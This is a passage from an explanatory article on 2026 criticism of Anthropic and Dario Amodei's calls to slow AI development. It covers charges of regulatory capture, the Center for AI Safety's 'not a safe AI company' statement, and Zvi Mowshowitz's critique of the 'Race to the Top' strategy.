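David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded in September by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if needed, according to a headline in The News International. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes the rules for its own benefit.

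The charge has some merit. If every leading company has to wait equally long, the wait tends to keep the current leaders ahead, and Anthropic is one of them. Amodei's promise that nobody has to give up a commercial advantage can be read as a promise to those who already have one. Established companies can also afford auditors more easily than newcomers can.

Amodei noted in the September essay that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because it supported regulation. Parts of his November proposal are hard to explain as self-protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He also says that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.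 A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one lenient national standard and protection from liability.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the second essay appeared. That fits the view that the voluntary measures cost the company little, but newly listed shares can move that much for many reasons.

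### "Not a safe AI company"

Other critics objected that Anthropic was not following Amodei's advice. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted his calls for a slowdown with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The comparison is slightly unfair, because most of the period METR measured came before those calls.

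The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized broader criticism. Its statement of 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said the company was racing to be first to build the self-improving AI it warned against. The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, the month of the Patel interview.

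In his second essay, published 12 days later, Amodei addresses the substance of this criticism. He denies that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is a rush to finish safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe version. He says the strategy is to adopt responsible practices and use competition to spread them. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

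But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has surely made mistakes in balancing the two, but thinks its record justifies the strategy because it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz doesn't think the bargain is a good one. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run its race to the top, that this pushes its rivals to run both races, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. He also slightly doubts the recruiting story, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values. His best point draws on a footnote in which Amodei grants that a company can set an example without being in the lead, only less powerfully. Anthropic's case for staying in front therefore depends on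 the extra influence being worth the extra speed, and Amodei supports that claim with his own judgment of the company's record.
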